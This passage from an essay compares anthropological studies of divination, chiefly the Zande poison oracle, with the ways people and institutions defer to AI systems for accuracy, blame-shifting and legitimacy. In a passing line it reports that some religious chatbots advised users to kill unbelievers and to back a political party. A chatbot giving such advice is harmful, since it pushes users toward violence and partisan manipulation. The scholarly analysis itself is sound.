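# The social functions of deferring to AI, apart from accuracy

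## What anthropologists found that divination does

Divination is the practice of reading signs, such as the fall of shells, the position of a planet or the death of a chicken, to seek answers to questions that ordinary inquiry cannot settle. It appears throughout history and in most parts of the world. Babylonian diviners had theories of why it worked, and Cicero wrote a treatise in 44 BCE doubting that it did. Scholars still disagree about what counts as divination. Most definitions rely on the word "supernatural", which is no easier to define. *Divination* (Hong, 2025) therefore separates a narrow sense, rituals for reading signs that people credit to some divine agency, from a broad sense, any cultural practice for obtaining information that seems implausible given present science. The broad sense is more useful for asking what the practice does for people. In that sense, divination is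 a recognised procedure for getting answers about hidden or future matters, though by present scientific knowledge those answers do not depend on the truth. Recognition matters because a private hunch gives other people no reason to go along with it.

European scholars of the late nineteenth century assumed that divination did not work and asked why people kept using it. The simplest answer, which Hong defends, is that people want accurate information and think divination provides it. Several twentieth-century anthropologists instead studied how a consultation affects relations between people. It can make a decision acceptable, shift blame, or end a quarrel, whether or not the answer is true. Hospitals, courts and companies that act on the outputs of AI systems may likewise do so for accuracy, for social effects like these, or for both.

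### The Zande poison oracle

Later writers return most often to the case of the Azande, who live around the divide between the Nile and Congo river basins. The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied them between 1926 and 1930, under colonial rule, and published *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* in 1937.

The Azande believed that a misfortune had two kinds of cause at once. Evans-Pritchard (1935), in *Witchcraft*, gave the example of a granary that falls on a man. Any Zande could see that termites had eaten through the supports. Witchcraft explained why the granary fell while that particular man was resting under it. Only witchcraft came from a person, so it was the only cause that anybody could do something about. The Azande thought of a witch as an ordinary neighbour who had inherited a substance in the belly and who felt envy or hatred. Being a witch was not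 a crime, and a sick man wanted to know whose witchcraft was hurting him now.

His kin therefore drew up a list of names, choosing "those with whom one is on bad terms", so a consultation always began with an existing grudge. Nobles were above suspicion. Evans-Pritchard also had the impression that people preferred to ask about women and about men without friends at court, who could not easily answer the insult, though he added that no Zande would have agreed with him. The kin usually shortened the list first with the rubbing-board oracle, which was cheaper, and then put the remaining names to the poison oracle, *benge*, which the Azande trusted above all others.

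*Bruxaria, Oráculos e Magia entre os Azande* (Evans-Pritchard, 2005), the Portuguese edition of his abridged book, describes the men meeting at the edge of the gardens, out of sight of the houses, usually between eight and nine in the morning. In his photograph *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* (Pitt Rivers Museum), an operator named Bandutua holds a fowl by the beak and pours in the liquid while the questioner sits nearby. The operator was often a boy or man in mourning, since mourners already kept the necessary taboos on sex and certain foods. The kin also liked to bring someone from outside the family who could later testify that they had consulted the oracle and done so properly. An accuser who could not show a valid verdict risked ridicule and perhaps a beating.

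The poison was a red powder made from a forest creeper. A chemist in England found an alkaloid resembling strychnine in a sample. The operator mixed the powder with water and squeezed the liquid through a filter of leaves into the beak of a small fowl. A small bird received about two doses and a large one as many as four. The questioner then spoke to the poison inside the bird, sometimes for five or ten minutes, explaining the history of the affair as he would before a prince's court. For example, he would repeatedly ask the poison oracle to kill the fowl if a particular man was making his kinsman ill, and to spare it if the man was not.

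The verdict was then tested on a second fowl, with the question reversed. When the first bird's death meant guilty, for example, the questioner asked the poison to spare the second if that verdict was true. The verdict stood only if one bird died and the other lived. Otherwise, the men had to ask again on another day. This also helped detect bad poison, because a batch that was too strong killed every bird and one that was too weak killed none. Azande often skipped the second test to save poison, but they considered it essential for questions about relations between two people, above all legal ones. In the two sessions that Evans-Pritchard recorded bird by bird, sixteen fowls took the poison and eight died.

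It would have been hard for the operator to rig the result, because he worked in front of the interested parties and they told him when to give another dose. *Oracles* (Leeson, 2014) quotes Evans-Pritchard's remark that he had seen birds die when it was in the operator's interest for them to live, and live when it was in his interest for them to die. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer later called this visible separation between the verdict and the man who delivers it "ostensive detachment".

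Once the kin had the name of the accused man, they cut a wing from the bird whose death had identified him, fanned out the feathers and fixed the wing to a pointed stick. One of them took it to the prince's local deputy, crouched, and explained what had happened. The deputy sent a messenger to the accused, who laid the wing on the ground and said only that the deputy had sent him about the patient's illness. Custom fixed the reply almost word for word. The accused said that he knew of no harm he had done, was sorry if he had done any, and wished the sick man well. He then sprayed a mouthful of water over the wing and asked the witchcraft in his belly to grow cool. Once the messenger had reported back, Evans-Pritchard wrote, "the matter is closed". If the patient recovered, his family praised the oracle. If he did not, they consulted it again to find out whether the apology had been insincere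 or a second witch was involved.

The most telling evidence is what the accused said in private. Many of them were Evans-Pritchard's servants, informants or friends, and he tried to talk to them soon after the messenger had gone. Some accepted the charge with resignation, while others called it silly or spiteful. Some of the latter said that their accusers had never consulted the oracle and had merely killed some chickens and put the wings on a stick. They would not have said so in public, and they still blew the water. One young man protested loudly because the same neighbour kept sending him wings. His father told him that the accusations were absurd, since autopsies on several kinsmen had found no witchcraft, but that blowing water did no harm and was what a good citizen did when asked.

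So a man could comply with a verdict that he thought false, but belief may still have mattered. Those who rejected a verdict blamed a sham consultation, a broken taboo or interference by a witch, and went on trusting the oracle in general. The accused also had a selfish reason to blow water, because a witch whose victim died could expect vengeance. A few men did lose their tempers. Evans-Pritchard saw or heard of several such scenes, including attacks on the messenger.

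Such a procedure might end a deadlock, in which each party prefers some settlement to none but no party will give way first. Two neighbours, for example, may both want to end a grudge, but neither will apologise without being asked. A valid verdict settles who apologises, and Leeson built a game-theoretic model on that possibility. Zeitlyn (2021), in *Divination and Ontologies*, also describes divination as an external means of breaking a deadlock. However, several of the scholars he cites mean one person who cannot decide, which is a different problem because that person has no opponent to placate.

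Evans-Pritchard gave several reasons why the accusations so seldom ended in a fight. Nobody could usefully dispute the poison oracle's verdict. The go-betweens kept the two households apart, and an insult to the deputy's messenger was an insult to the prince. The neighbours also had to go on living side by side. These reasons are plausible, but they are interpretation. He observed the wings, the water and the politeness, but he had no Zande district without oracles to compare, so he could not show that quarrels would have gone worse without them. There might have been fewer quarrels, because the same beliefs produced both the accusations and the remedy. By his account, nearly every commoner outside the circle of influential men at court had been accused at some time.

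Evans-Pritchard had even less evidence about the courts, because the colonial government had stripped the poison oracle of its legal force before he arrived, and he depended mainly on what people told him about its use at the king's court. In the old kingdom, the oracle decided charges of adultery and of murder by witchcraft. *Spiders In and Out of Court, or, 'The Long Legs of the Law'* recounts that a case could go up to the king's own oracle, which used the same poison in the same way. The Azande thought the king's poison was more reliable because his servants guarded it better from pollution, though an outsider is more likely to notice that the most powerful man had the final say.

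*Benge* has since disappeared. Markó reports in *Deaths by guns will never outnumber magic* that the Azande still speak of it with sorrow and have adopted a neighbouring people's oracle, *dabaya*, in which the operator cuts a chicken's throat and reads the answer from where and in what posture it dies. The Azande evidently want something from an oracle, but their borrowing a new one is as consistent with a wish for information as with a need to settle quarrels.

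### Making a choice impersonal

Legitimation means making a decision acceptable to those who must live with it or could challenge it. In *Divination and Its Social Contexts* (1963), George Park argued that divination does this by making a personal choice impersonal. His example was the choice of a house site. A man who decides where to build also decides whom to live beside and whom to leave, and the people he leaves may take it personally. If a diviner picks the site, the man can move without having passed judgement on anyone.

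Park did not test this argument against house moves made without a diviner, but the Zande material lends it some support. A commoner who wanted a new home had to ask the oracle first. Evans-Pritchard listed this among some thirty occasions on which a man who failed to ask would have gone against custom and might have lost standing. Others included a daughter's marriage, a long journey and a prince's attempt to foresee what the British district commissioner would do. A guest about to go home might ask his rubbing-board whether to leave openly or slip away before dawn so that no witch could follow him. If the answer was to slip away, he told his host and left in the dark, and the rest of the household took no offence that he had not said goodbye. If the answer was that he could go by day but faced witchcraft on the road, he wandered off as though for a stroll, sometimes without a word even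 to his host, who understood why. Evans-Pritchard often found that behaviour he had thought rude or shifty was obedience to an oracle, which other Azande understood without explanation.

People also abused this. A man could get out of a duty by pleading an unfavourable verdict, or could lie and claim a consultation that had never taken place. Such a lie is worth telling only where others accept a verdict as a good reason, so it is rather strong evidence that divination made decisions legitimate. The excuse was temporary, however, because the people to whom he owed the duty would try to find the witch who threatened him and persuade that witch to stop.

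Evans-Pritchard kept a stock of oracle poison, let his neighbours use it on their fowls, and ran his household by the results. He found this as satisfactory a way of managing his affairs as any other he knew. He explained that among the Azande, the oracle gave the only arguments that could convince and calm people. He did not believe in the oracle, so his satisfaction cannot have come from trusting its answers.

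One of the sessions he recorded concerns a house, and it counts against the theory. A man named Bamina wanted to know whether he would die if he moved into the home he had just built. The fowl died, which meant yes. The answer was also yes if he stayed in his old home, and no if he went to live in another settlement, but the confirming test contradicted the no. One man present suggested that the oracle was tired, like a chief who has sat through hours of cases. Another thought it foresaw some trouble short of death. The session gave Bamina no site, and the company took the whole series as a bad sign and began to discuss who was threatening him.

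Access to the oracle was also unequal. Custom barred almost all women from the poison oracle, and poor or young men had to ask an older relative to consult it for them. Older men could ask the oracle about a young man and accuse him of adultery if the fowl given the poison died. Evans-Pritchard counted control of the oracle among the main sources of older men's prestige. People may accept a decision only because they have no means of getting a different one, and readers of the ethnography cannot always distinguish this from consent.

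### Bringing quarrels into the open, and directing blame

Victor Turner, who worked among the Ndembu in what is now Zambia, described a much more active diviner. *Divination* (Espírito Santo, 2019) summarises the account of basket divination in his 1975 book. The diviner keeps a collection of small figures, many of which represent human beings in various postures. He asks a question, tosses the figures in a round flat basket, and looks at which ones have come to the top. He does this three times and fits the general meaning of the figures to the case before him. His clients are usually a family with a sick or unlucky member, and the witch he has to identify may be a relative who stands to gain politically from the victim's death. He therefore needs a good sense of which faction is strong and which is weak, partly for his own safety. Turner called the result "a form of social analysis" that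 brings hidden conflicts to light so that the group can deal with them by established means.

The Ndembu diviner's judgement goes into the answer, whereas no Zande operator of the poison oracle could choose which fowl died. If Turner was right, part of the benefit of Ndembu divination comes from consulting a shrewd outsider who knows something true about the family, even if witches do not exist and, by present science, the basket itself is uninformative.

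Turner describes the figures, the tosses and the questions, but his claim that the procedure heals the group is an interpretation, and others who studied similar oracles did not find the same thing. Filip De Boeck and René Devisch, who wrote about basket divination among the Luunda and the Yaka, objected that Turner treated a session as a script that stands for social life. In the sessions they studied, the meanings stayed open, repair was not necessarily the aim, and one social drama could lead to several more. Zeitlyn, who has worked on spider divination among the Mambila of Cameroon, complains more broadly that most accounts of divination are idealised and that few compare what people say they do with what they do. Idealised accounts make it easy to conclude that divination restores harmony.

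Turner also wrote that divination serves to "allocate blame in situations of misfortune". An extreme case comes from China's Han dynasty, which kept officials to watch the sky because a bad sign there counted as a comment on the government. In the spring of 7 BCE they reported that Mars was lingering near the Heart, a group of stars in Scorpius, and contemporaries read this as a threat to the emperor's life. Emperor Cheng, who died later that spring, reproached his chancellor, Zhai Fangjin, for the state of the realm, and Zhai killed himself.

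The historian of science Huang Yi-long later calculated that Mars had been nowhere near the Heart, so somebody had made the omen up. The dynasty's official history records the chancellor's death, and the astronomical calculation is evidence of the fabrication, so both are better supported than most claims about what divination does. No surviving document settles whether the report was meant to move responsibility from the emperor to a minister or to help Zhai's rivals get rid of him. The episode does show that a false sign could fix blame on a particular man as effectively as a true one, provided that the people who mattered treated it as a sign.

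### The Naskapi hunters

Omar Khayyam Moore proposed another kind of benefit in 1957. The Naskapi, who hunted caribou on the Labrador peninsula, held an animal's shoulder blade over the fire and read the cracks and scorch marks as a guide to where to hunt. Moore argued that this might have helped keep them alive. Hunters who go back to the places where they last succeeded will use up the game there, and the animals may learn to stay away. Because the cracks didn't depend on past hunts, following them would have spread the Naskapi's hunting at random and kept them from repeating the patterns they had learned from experience.

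Divination could help the hunters in this way even if its answers were not true, as long as they were unrelated to what the hunters believe about the caribou. But a social function is an effect of a practice on relations between people that helps to explain why the practice continues. The gain here would be meat, which a man hunting alone could also enjoy, so it is not a social function.

The evidence for Moore's argument is weak. Moore drew on Frank Speck's earlier ethnography, which recorded that the Naskapi read the bones and how they did it. Moore inferred that the readings randomised where they hunted and that they benefited from this. That inference depends on several things all being true. The hunters must have gone where the bone pointed, even when they had fresh tracks to follow. The cracks must have varied without a pattern, though shoulder blades are much alike in shape and a man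 may hold each one to the fire in the same way. Without the bone, the hunters must have fallen into habits that reduced their catch. Lothar Vollweiler and Alison Sanchez challenged the argument in *Divination: "Adaptive" from Whose Perspective?* (1983). Nobody had measured a benefit. A test would have needed at least a count of the caribou that hunters took when they followed the bone and when they did not, and Moore had no such count.

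## What it means for deference to have a function apart from accuracy

Suppose Moore had counted the caribou and found that hunters who followed the bone brought home more. He would have shown that reading bones had a useful effect, but not why the Naskapi did it. They might have had quite different reasons and never noticed that they were bringing home more. Claims about AI can have the same gap. Suppose judges who follow a risk score, a computed estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend, receive less criticism afterwards. That effect on blame may not explain why the court uses the score. The court may have bought it to save time and kept it because nobody cancelled the contract.

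### When an effect is also a function

The sociologist Robert Merton (1957), in *Manifest and Latent Functions*, distinguished people's reasons for doing something from its consequences. A consequence that helps a person or group to adapt is a manifest function if people intended it, and a latent function if they neither intended nor recognised it. The Hopi, for example, hold ceremonies to bring rain. Merton thought that dismissing these as superstition labelled them without explaining them. Although the ceremonies do not produce rain, they bring scattered people together, which may strengthen the group.

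Merton also noticed that social scientists readily look for such side effects when a practice plainly cannot achieve its aim, but much less often when it can. They may therefore fail to ask about an algorithm that is right fairly often what anthropologists ask about divination by poisoning chickens. His two terms don't fit every case easily. A manager who buys a forecasting system partly to have something to blame intends that effect, so it is not latent, but he is unlikely to admit it openly.

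The philosopher Jon Elster objected to the step from "this benefits somebody" to "this exists because it benefits somebody". He named the boldest version of this inference after the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski. According to AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation*, a summary of Elster's chapter, Malinowski's principle holds that all social phenomena have beneficial consequences that explain them. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster accused Marxist writers of assuming that every institution in a capitalist society serves capitalism and survives for that reason. When an institution plainly hurt capitalists, these writers could say that it would help them in the long run. Theories of divination can become just as hard to refute. If a consultation ends a quarrel, a determined theorist can say that it restored harmony, and if it starts one, that it brought a hidden conflict into the open.

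Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025), in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, set a stricter standard. A function explains why a practice exists only if the practice is there because of what it does. Since an effect cannot cause something that came before it, earlier effects must have kept the practice going. They contrast this with using a knife to tighten a screw, which is the knife's role at that moment but does not explain why people make knives. Similarly, an official may use a fraud score to justify a cut she already wanted, but that would explain little about why her agency has fraud scores.

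For AI, the necessary feedback could take several forms. A hospital might hold an inquiry into doctors who overrode a computer's warning and lost a patient, but not into those who heeded it. Their colleagues would learn to heed the warnings, and the habit would spread without anyone planning it. Or the hospital's managers might notice that complaints had fallen since they bought the system, and renew the contract. In either case, protection from blame would be a function of the system, because it helped keep the system in use.

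Formal models usually establish something weaker, namely why a type of practice would tend to emerge under certain conditions. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa describe this kind of argument, which explains little about how any real example came about. Leeson's model of the Zande oracle is best read this way. It can show that feuding neighbours would gain from an oracle, but only historical evidence could show that the Azande kept theirs for that reason.

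### Whether the method needs believers

Writers on this subject often conflate a method's actual accuracy, how accurate a person believes it is, and how accurate that person thinks others believe it is. A diagnostic system might be right in 70 per cent of cases, while the doctor using it thinks the figure is 80 per cent and expects a dead patient's family to regard the system as almost infallible. If the doctor follows the system to avoid blame, what the doctor expects the family to believe matters more than the system's actual accuracy or the doctor's own estimate of it.

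Ze Hong and Joseph Henrich, who study how beliefs spread, have made the strongest case against the starting point of social-function theories. In *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices* (2021), they begin with what diviners' clients do and treat divination as a technology for getting information, much like a blood test. Hong later developed the argument at greater length.

Clients repeat the procedure, which is evidence that they want an accurate answer from it. In the 1950s, the Tiv of West Africa were satisfied only when at least four signs from a divining chain agreed. In Taiwan, people who throw divining blocks called *poe* usually need three favourable results in a row, and the Azande reversed the question for a second fowl. Lisa Raphals, who compared divination in ancient Greece and China, notes that Greek armies kept sacrificing and reading the signs. If the purpose had been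 to raise morale or create agreement, the generals should have stopped as soon as they had the answer they wanted. Repetition doesn't show that people get an accurate answer, however, because it cannot make an uninformative method informative. If a throw of the blocks is like a coin toss, as Hong suggests, three favourable results in a row will come up one time in eight, whatever the truth is.

Clients also test the diviner. Among the Gisu of Uganda, a diviner suggested to a sick schoolboy ancestral powers, then ghosts, then witchcraft, and finally listed women's names. The boy rejected everything. He later admitted that he did suspect witchcraft and that one of the names was a real possibility, but he had wanted the diviner to tell him without help. Hong and Henrich interviewed 76 Wa and Yi villagers in south-western China, and 96 per cent thought that some diviners were better than others.

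Another sign is that clients often prefer diviners they don't know, since a diviner who already knows the family could pass off common knowledge as insight. The Gisu tend to visit distant diviners who will not have heard the local gossip, and the Chagga-Rombo of Kilimanjaro choose diviners from other villages.

Hong and Henrich infer from such behaviour that people consult diviners to learn something true. Some of the evidence supports this less well, because a stranger, who has no side to take, is also useful to a family that wants its enemies to accept the verdict. Hong notes that people seek outside or additional diviners when they need the verdict to look objective, especially in accusations of witchcraft. If a diviner identified a Shona woman as a witch, she could sometimes demand a second diviner. If he agreed with the first, her husband would send her home and end the marriage. An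 outsider cannot easily tell whether such a family is checking that the verdict is true or making sure that nobody can complain about it.

Private consultations are more informative. Hong and Henrich's *Instrumentality, Empiricism, and Rationality in Nuosu Divination* reports on fieldwork among the Nuosu, the largest branch of the Yi. When someone falls ill, the family rubs an egg over the patient's body, and a diviner drops the yolk into a bowl of water and reads the bubbles to find out which dead relative is responsible. Only two people need to be present, and outside the markets the consultation usually takes less than ten minutes, so there is hardly any audience to win over. Clients still ask for second opinions and sometimes tell the diviner, "don't hide anything, just tell it as it is". Many of the researchers' Nuosu friends were reluctant to go for fear of bad news, which would be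 odd if they went for comfort.

A Greek general could use a good omen to encourage his soldiers only if they thought that the body of a sacrificed animal carried a message from the gods. China's Yongzheng Emperor, whose enemies accused him of usurping the throne, claimed that a spell of unusually clear water in the Yellow River showed his dead father's approval. The historian Mark Elvin remarked that nobody knows what the emperor thought, but that he must have expected many people to find the claim persuasive. Otherwise he would have risked ridicule. If people must believe in the method before it can help a ruler or a village, then its social effects cannot fully explain why people use it.

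Merton's distinction limits what we can conclude from evidence about clients. Even if they want only the truth, divination may last partly because it settles their quarrels. Hong accepts that divination can have social effects and objects only to explanations that leave out the participants' beliefs. The argument about the audience is harder to answer because it concerns how those effects come about.

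### How belief survives without accuracy

Hong explains why people who check so carefully still do not discover that the method fails. Belief in a method depends on how plausible it seems before any evidence comes in and how often it then appears to succeed. People who assume that the dead can make the living ill will find it reasonable to ask which dead person is responsible. People raised on a mechanical picture of the world doubt the egg method before they have seen any results.

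Apparent success can differ greatly from real success. A method for predicting the sex of an unborn child will be right about half the time by luck alone. Yet about 90 per cent of the predictions that Hong and a colleague collected from Chinese historical texts had come true. Selective reporting can easily produce that figure. If people report every success but only one in nine failures, a 50 per cent success rate will look like 90 per cent.

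In 17 of the 23 egg readings that Hong and Henrich recorded, the diviner also named the patient's symptoms, and clients agreed with about 46 per cent of these guesses. Many of the guesses were about common things such as headaches, and a diviner who was wrong about the past could say that the event was still to come. One young man complained that everybody has headaches and everybody owns something red. But the Nuosu usually doubt particular diviners and still trust divination itself, though they don't think it infallible. When the researchers asked 47 Yi adults how often divination or magic works, the average answer was 64 per cent of the time, and 9 per cent said never.

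Hong and Henrich built a simulation to see how such beliefs could persist in a population. Each simulated person starts with some expectation about the method and revises it based on personal experience and what others report and do. The method works one time in ten. People's average estimate settled at 11 per cent when they started without a strong expectation, and at 34 per cent when they started with a strong expectation in the method's favour. The second estimate stayed high because every new generation began with the same expectation and had to learn from experience again. Estimates also rose when failures went unreported.

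The simulation also shows why it is hard to infer people's beliefs from their behaviour. A person consults the diviner if the chance of success, *p*, is greater than the cost divided by the benefit, *c*/*b*. If a cure is worth ten times the diviner's fee, anybody who gives the method more than a 10 per cent chance will go. An observer cannot tell which clients are convinced and which are only desperate, and may conclude that they all have great faith in the diviner. When Hong and Henrich raised the ratio of benefit to cost from five to ten, the average estimate of the chance of success rose from about 9 to about 14 per cent, although the method was no better. Doubling the ratio again made no further difference. An employee who sees the whole office using an AI system could make the same mistake, since colleagues may use it only because they have little to lose by trying it.

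A practice can have social functions without being accurate, but it can hardly have them unless people think that someone believes in it. The people who take part need not believe in it themselves. Zande men apologised over verdicts that they privately called silly, and whoever invented the omen of 7 BCE knew that it was false. It is even possible that nobody believes in a practice and everyone complies because they think the others believe. That arrangement would last only as long as people kept their doubts to themselves.

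### What a coin can and cannot settle

Deference seems to have at least one social function, settling disputes, that doesn't require belief in accuracy. Believing that the procedure is fair can be enough. For example, two cricket captains toss a coin to determine who will choose whether to bat. Neither thinks the toss is a way to find out who should choose, but both accept the result because neither could control it and both had agreed to the toss beforehand.

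Because the captains' question has no right answer and each has an equal claim to choose, the loser suffers no injustice. A man accused of adultery, by contrast, knows that he either did it or did not, and that a coin toss cannot reveal which. If a court convicted him on a toss, he would have no reason to accept the verdict, and the judge could not defend it on appeal. The Taiwanese blocks also fall at random, but people use them to ask what a god wants, which no one would ask a coin. They do so because they think a god may influence how the blocks land.

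Many of the questions that institutions put to AI, such as whether a tumour is malignant or a claimant has lied, have a correct answer, unlike the question of who should bat first. A system can hardly make a decision on such a question acceptable, or protect the person who made it, unless somebody whose opinion matters thinks the system is accurate, or at least more accurate than the alternatives. Breaking a deadlock requires less confidence in the system's accuracy, provided the parties care more about reaching a settlement than about which one they get.

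### Other reasons to follow a machine

Deference here means acting on an output because the system gave it, without deciding the question for oneself. People can defer for reasons unrelated to other people.

The best reason to defer to an AI system is that it is a better judge. Suppose that a doctor is right about 80 per cent of yes-or-no diagnoses, that a system is right about 90 per cent, and that their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases, they will disagree on about 26, and the system will be right in about 18 of those. A doctor who always trusted her own opinion would therefore be wrong in more than two-thirds of their disagreements. Lange (2025) calls this the track-record argument in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. Some philosophers, including Linda Zagzebski, have concluded from it that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons altogether, because combining the two would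 only reduce accuracy.

Lange thinks that this goes too far for AI, because a system can miss something that the user knows, and its opacity makes the omission hard to spot. He argues that the output should instead count as one strong reason among others. The user should follow it by default, except when the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system probably did not take into account. In the example above, these exceptions will improve the results only if the doctor is right in more than half of the disagreements they cover. A doctor who defers on these grounds has no reason to act differently when somebody is watching.

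People also defer to save effort. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, describe deference as a way of shifting mental work onto a tool, and argue that people do this with hard questions when they think the tool knows better than they do. They cite a finding that fewer than 1 per cent of people who see Google's AI-written summaries click a link to check them. Most of those people are probably alone and answerable to nobody, so their behaviour needs no social explanation. Many may be acting sensibly, since a fact such as a film's release date is seldom worth checking.

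Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is harder to defend. It occurs regardless of any social rewards and can affect people who would lose a great deal from an error. Lack and colleagues suspect that the "chain of thought" many current AI systems display encourages misplaced trust. It looks like a person's step-by-step reasoning but may not reflect how the system reached its answer. If users take it as a sign of understanding, they will think the system is more accurate, whether or not it is. This argument concerns how people read such text, and Lack and colleagues do not claim to have shown that displaying it increases deference.

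### How to tell the reasons apart

One person may have several of these reasons at once. A benefits officer might follow a fraud score because she thinks it is accurate, because she has forty more files to read, and because nobody has ever got into trouble for following it. But these reasons would lead to different behaviour if circumstances changed.

| Main reason for deferring | If others will see the decision or assign blame | If the output is inconvenient | If people learn that the system is often wrong |
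|---|---|---|---|
| The system is a better judge | Little change | The person follows it anyway | The person stops, unless the alternative is worse |
| It saves effort | The person checks more | The person follows it if arguing would take longer | The person checks more where errors are costly |
| Automation bias | Little change, or somewhat more checking | The person often follows it anyway | The person may carry on from habit |
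| It makes the decision acceptable or gives cover | The person defers more, if the audience trusts the system | The person leaves it out if possible | The person carries on until the audience finds out |

An experiment to test whether people defer to AI more in public should change only who will learn of the decision. Comparing trivial private decisions with important public ones would mislead, because people also check more carefully when more is at stake. The experimenter must also know what the audience wants. If patients want to hear a doctor's own opinion, a doctor who cares about being accepted may rely on AI less in front of them, and the reason would still be social.

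Selective citation is easier to observe, at least where the system keeps a log, because researchers can compare the outputs officials received with those they mentioned in their decisions. If officials cite a score when it supports them and ignore it when it does not, they are using it for legitimation or cover. Those who had already made up their minds are not, strictly speaking, deferring. However, citing the score helps them only if somebody else will accept it as a reason, as was true of the consultations that some Azande invented. Researchers need the log because someone who honestly trusts a system may remember its successes and forget its failures, as the Chinese writers or their sources seem to have done.

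Evidence that people keep deferring to a system after learning of its poor accuracy needs the most careful interpretation, because they may still be deferring for the sake of accuracy. A system that is right 60 per cent of the time is still better than a person who is right 55 per cent of the time, so deferring to it can be rational. Users may also blame the errors on one version of the system, as the Nuosu blame one diviner, and go on believing in the rest. Researchers therefore have to ask what people believe after learning of the poor accuracy, and compare the system with whatever those people would otherwise have used.

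Researchers could learn more by telling one group of officials in confidence that a system performs worse than they do, and telling a second group that the public has heard this too. Officials who followed the system for its accuracy should stop in both groups. Those who followed it to avoid blame should stop only in the second, because the system would no longer protect them once the public knew it performed worse.

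All these tests concern the motives of individuals. Whether a motive amounts to a function depends on which systems institutions keep, so testing for one would take years of records of the contracts they renewed and dropped. If agencies kept inaccurate systems that had reduced complaints and dropped accurate ones that had increased them, those records would be evidence of the feedback that Elster requires of a functional explanation.

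## Making a decision acceptable

A man who accuses his rival of witchcraft seems to be pursuing a grudge, but if a fowl dies when he puts the rival's name to the poison oracle, the accusation no longer seems to be his own. Boyer (2020), in *Why divination?*, argues that this ostensive detachment makes divination persuasive. When people can see that a diviner did not come up with an answer, they assume, without much thought, that nobody's intentions or interests shaped it. This assumption matters most when an answer will seriously harm somebody, and Boyer thinks it helps to explain why many small-scale societies require divination before important collective decisions.

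Detachment only removes a reason to think an answer false. CASTAC's *On Algorithmic Divination*, an essay by three anthropologists, quotes Boyer reasoning this way about clients who travel a long way to see a diviner. Distance does not make a diviner more reliable, but a local one may be biased. Removing that suspicion can be enough to make an answer more informative. Suppose the neighbours believe that the rival's enemy would accuse him whether or not he was guilty. They then learn nothing from the accusation, even if the accuser knows the man better than anyone. They would learn more from an oracle that they expect to pick out guilty people only slightly more often than innocent ones.

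*"Following the science" is a dangerous illusion* extends the argument to politicians. Boyer argues that leaders who say they are following the science use it as others use entrails, to avoid conflict and make a choice look inevitable. They can do this by blurring the difference between predicting how likely an outcome is and recommending what to do about it. An epidemiologist may predict how many people will die if the schools stay open, but whether to close them also depends on how much a year of lost schooling matters, which somebody has to decide. In court, a score may put a defendant's chance of rearrest at 30 per cent, but a person has to choose the level of risk that justifies locking someone up.

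### Oracles and chatbots

The CASTAC essay applies ostensive detachment to algorithms. Algorithms are not random like a diviner's dice, because people design them, but the essay suggests that the amount of data has a similar effect. No one could read millions of records, so the conclusion does not seem to come from a person.

One of the three anthropologists watched a team of programmers use ChatGPT in September 2023 to translate code between programming languages. They consulted it much as they would a senior colleague. The essay claims that divination is not about accuracy, and that the accuracy of machine-learning forecasts during the Covid pandemic mattered much less than the hope and consensus that came from making them. It offers no evidence about how people used the forecasts, and the programmers are a poor example because they could run the translated code to see whether it worked.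 The essay also cites Hong and Henrich on how people explain away a diviner's failures, although those two argued that clients consult diviners to learn the truth.

In the article *Deus ex machina* (2023), the anthropologist Keane and the legal scholar Shapiro discuss what they call godbots, chatbots that answer moral questions in the voice of Krishna or Jesus. They think godbots are only an extreme case of what makes any chatbot appealing. Its workings are hidden, it seems to know more than any person could, and it gives a single confident answer. In *Are you there, AI?*, a University of Michigan interview, Keane compares this with ordinary advice. When a friend tells him what to do, he can allow for the friend's background and their history together. He cannot do that with an algorithm, because he cannot see whose opinions went into it. His example is the Moral Machine, an online game in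 which more than a million people chose whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not save everyone. The players were overwhelmingly men under 35 who liked computer games, which the total number of players does not reveal.

Part of this criticism is out of date, because many chatbots now link to sources and express doubt, as Keane and Shapiro wanted, though a list of links does not show how the system weighed the sources. Their argument also combines properties that can occur separately. A salesman may be confident and secretive without seeming detached, because everyone knows what he wants. Confidence and secrecy make an adviser seem detached only if the listener cannot think of anybody who would gain from the advice.

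### Where the comparison fails

The Zande operator worked in front of the people whose interests were at stake, but a defendant doesn't see his risk score being produced. He usually has to take the word of the algorithm's users that nobody manipulated the result, and sometimes somebody has. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, cites research on court officers who adjust what they enter until the score agrees with their own opinion.

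Keane and Shapiro write that AI seems independent of its creators but is not, and that divination is similar because diviners interpret the signs. This is true of the Ndembu diviner with his basket, but much less true of *benge*, because nobody could choose which fowl died. AI systems have owners, who can alter them and may profit from particular answers. Keane and Shapiro warn that a swindler could program a godbot to demand money, and report that some Krishna chatbots had already advised users to kill unbelievers and to support India's ruling party.

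Even an owner with no such motive has to train the system on records that people made. If the police have searched one neighbourhood more than another, they will have arrested more of its residents, and a formula that counts arrests will give those residents higher scores than equally law-abiding people elsewhere. The anthropologist Matthew Gwynfryn Thomas adds in *The Age of Digital Divination* (Sapiens) that most divination affects one person or family, while a company or state can apply the same biased system to a whole population.

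AI also has a measurable error rate. Lazaro (2023), in *Algorithmic Divination*, compares big-data enthusiasts' claim that prediction matters more than explanation with an argument in Cicero's treatise on divination. Cicero has his brother Quintus argue that we should judge divination by its results and not ask how it works, since people have checked and recorded the signs for ages. The two arguments are strikingly alike, but the one for AI can have better evidence behind it. A list of successes proves little, whereas a court can count every released defendant who failed to come back, including those with low risk scores.

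Even so, the count is incomplete, because a court never learns what the people it detained would have done if released. Cearns (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, describes a harder case, in which a British local authority used private software to predict which children were at risk, based on records of matters such as their parents' debts and mental health. If social workers visit a family after a warning and the child comes to no harm, the visit may have prevented it or the warning may have been wrong, and neither the social workers nor the family can tell which. Thomas notes that people outside the field cannot check a machine's accuracy for themselves, just as they cannot check a diviner's. So although critics of an AI system can cite a count, which critics of the oracle could not, they need someone with access to the records to produce it.

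### Calculation as a defence and a display

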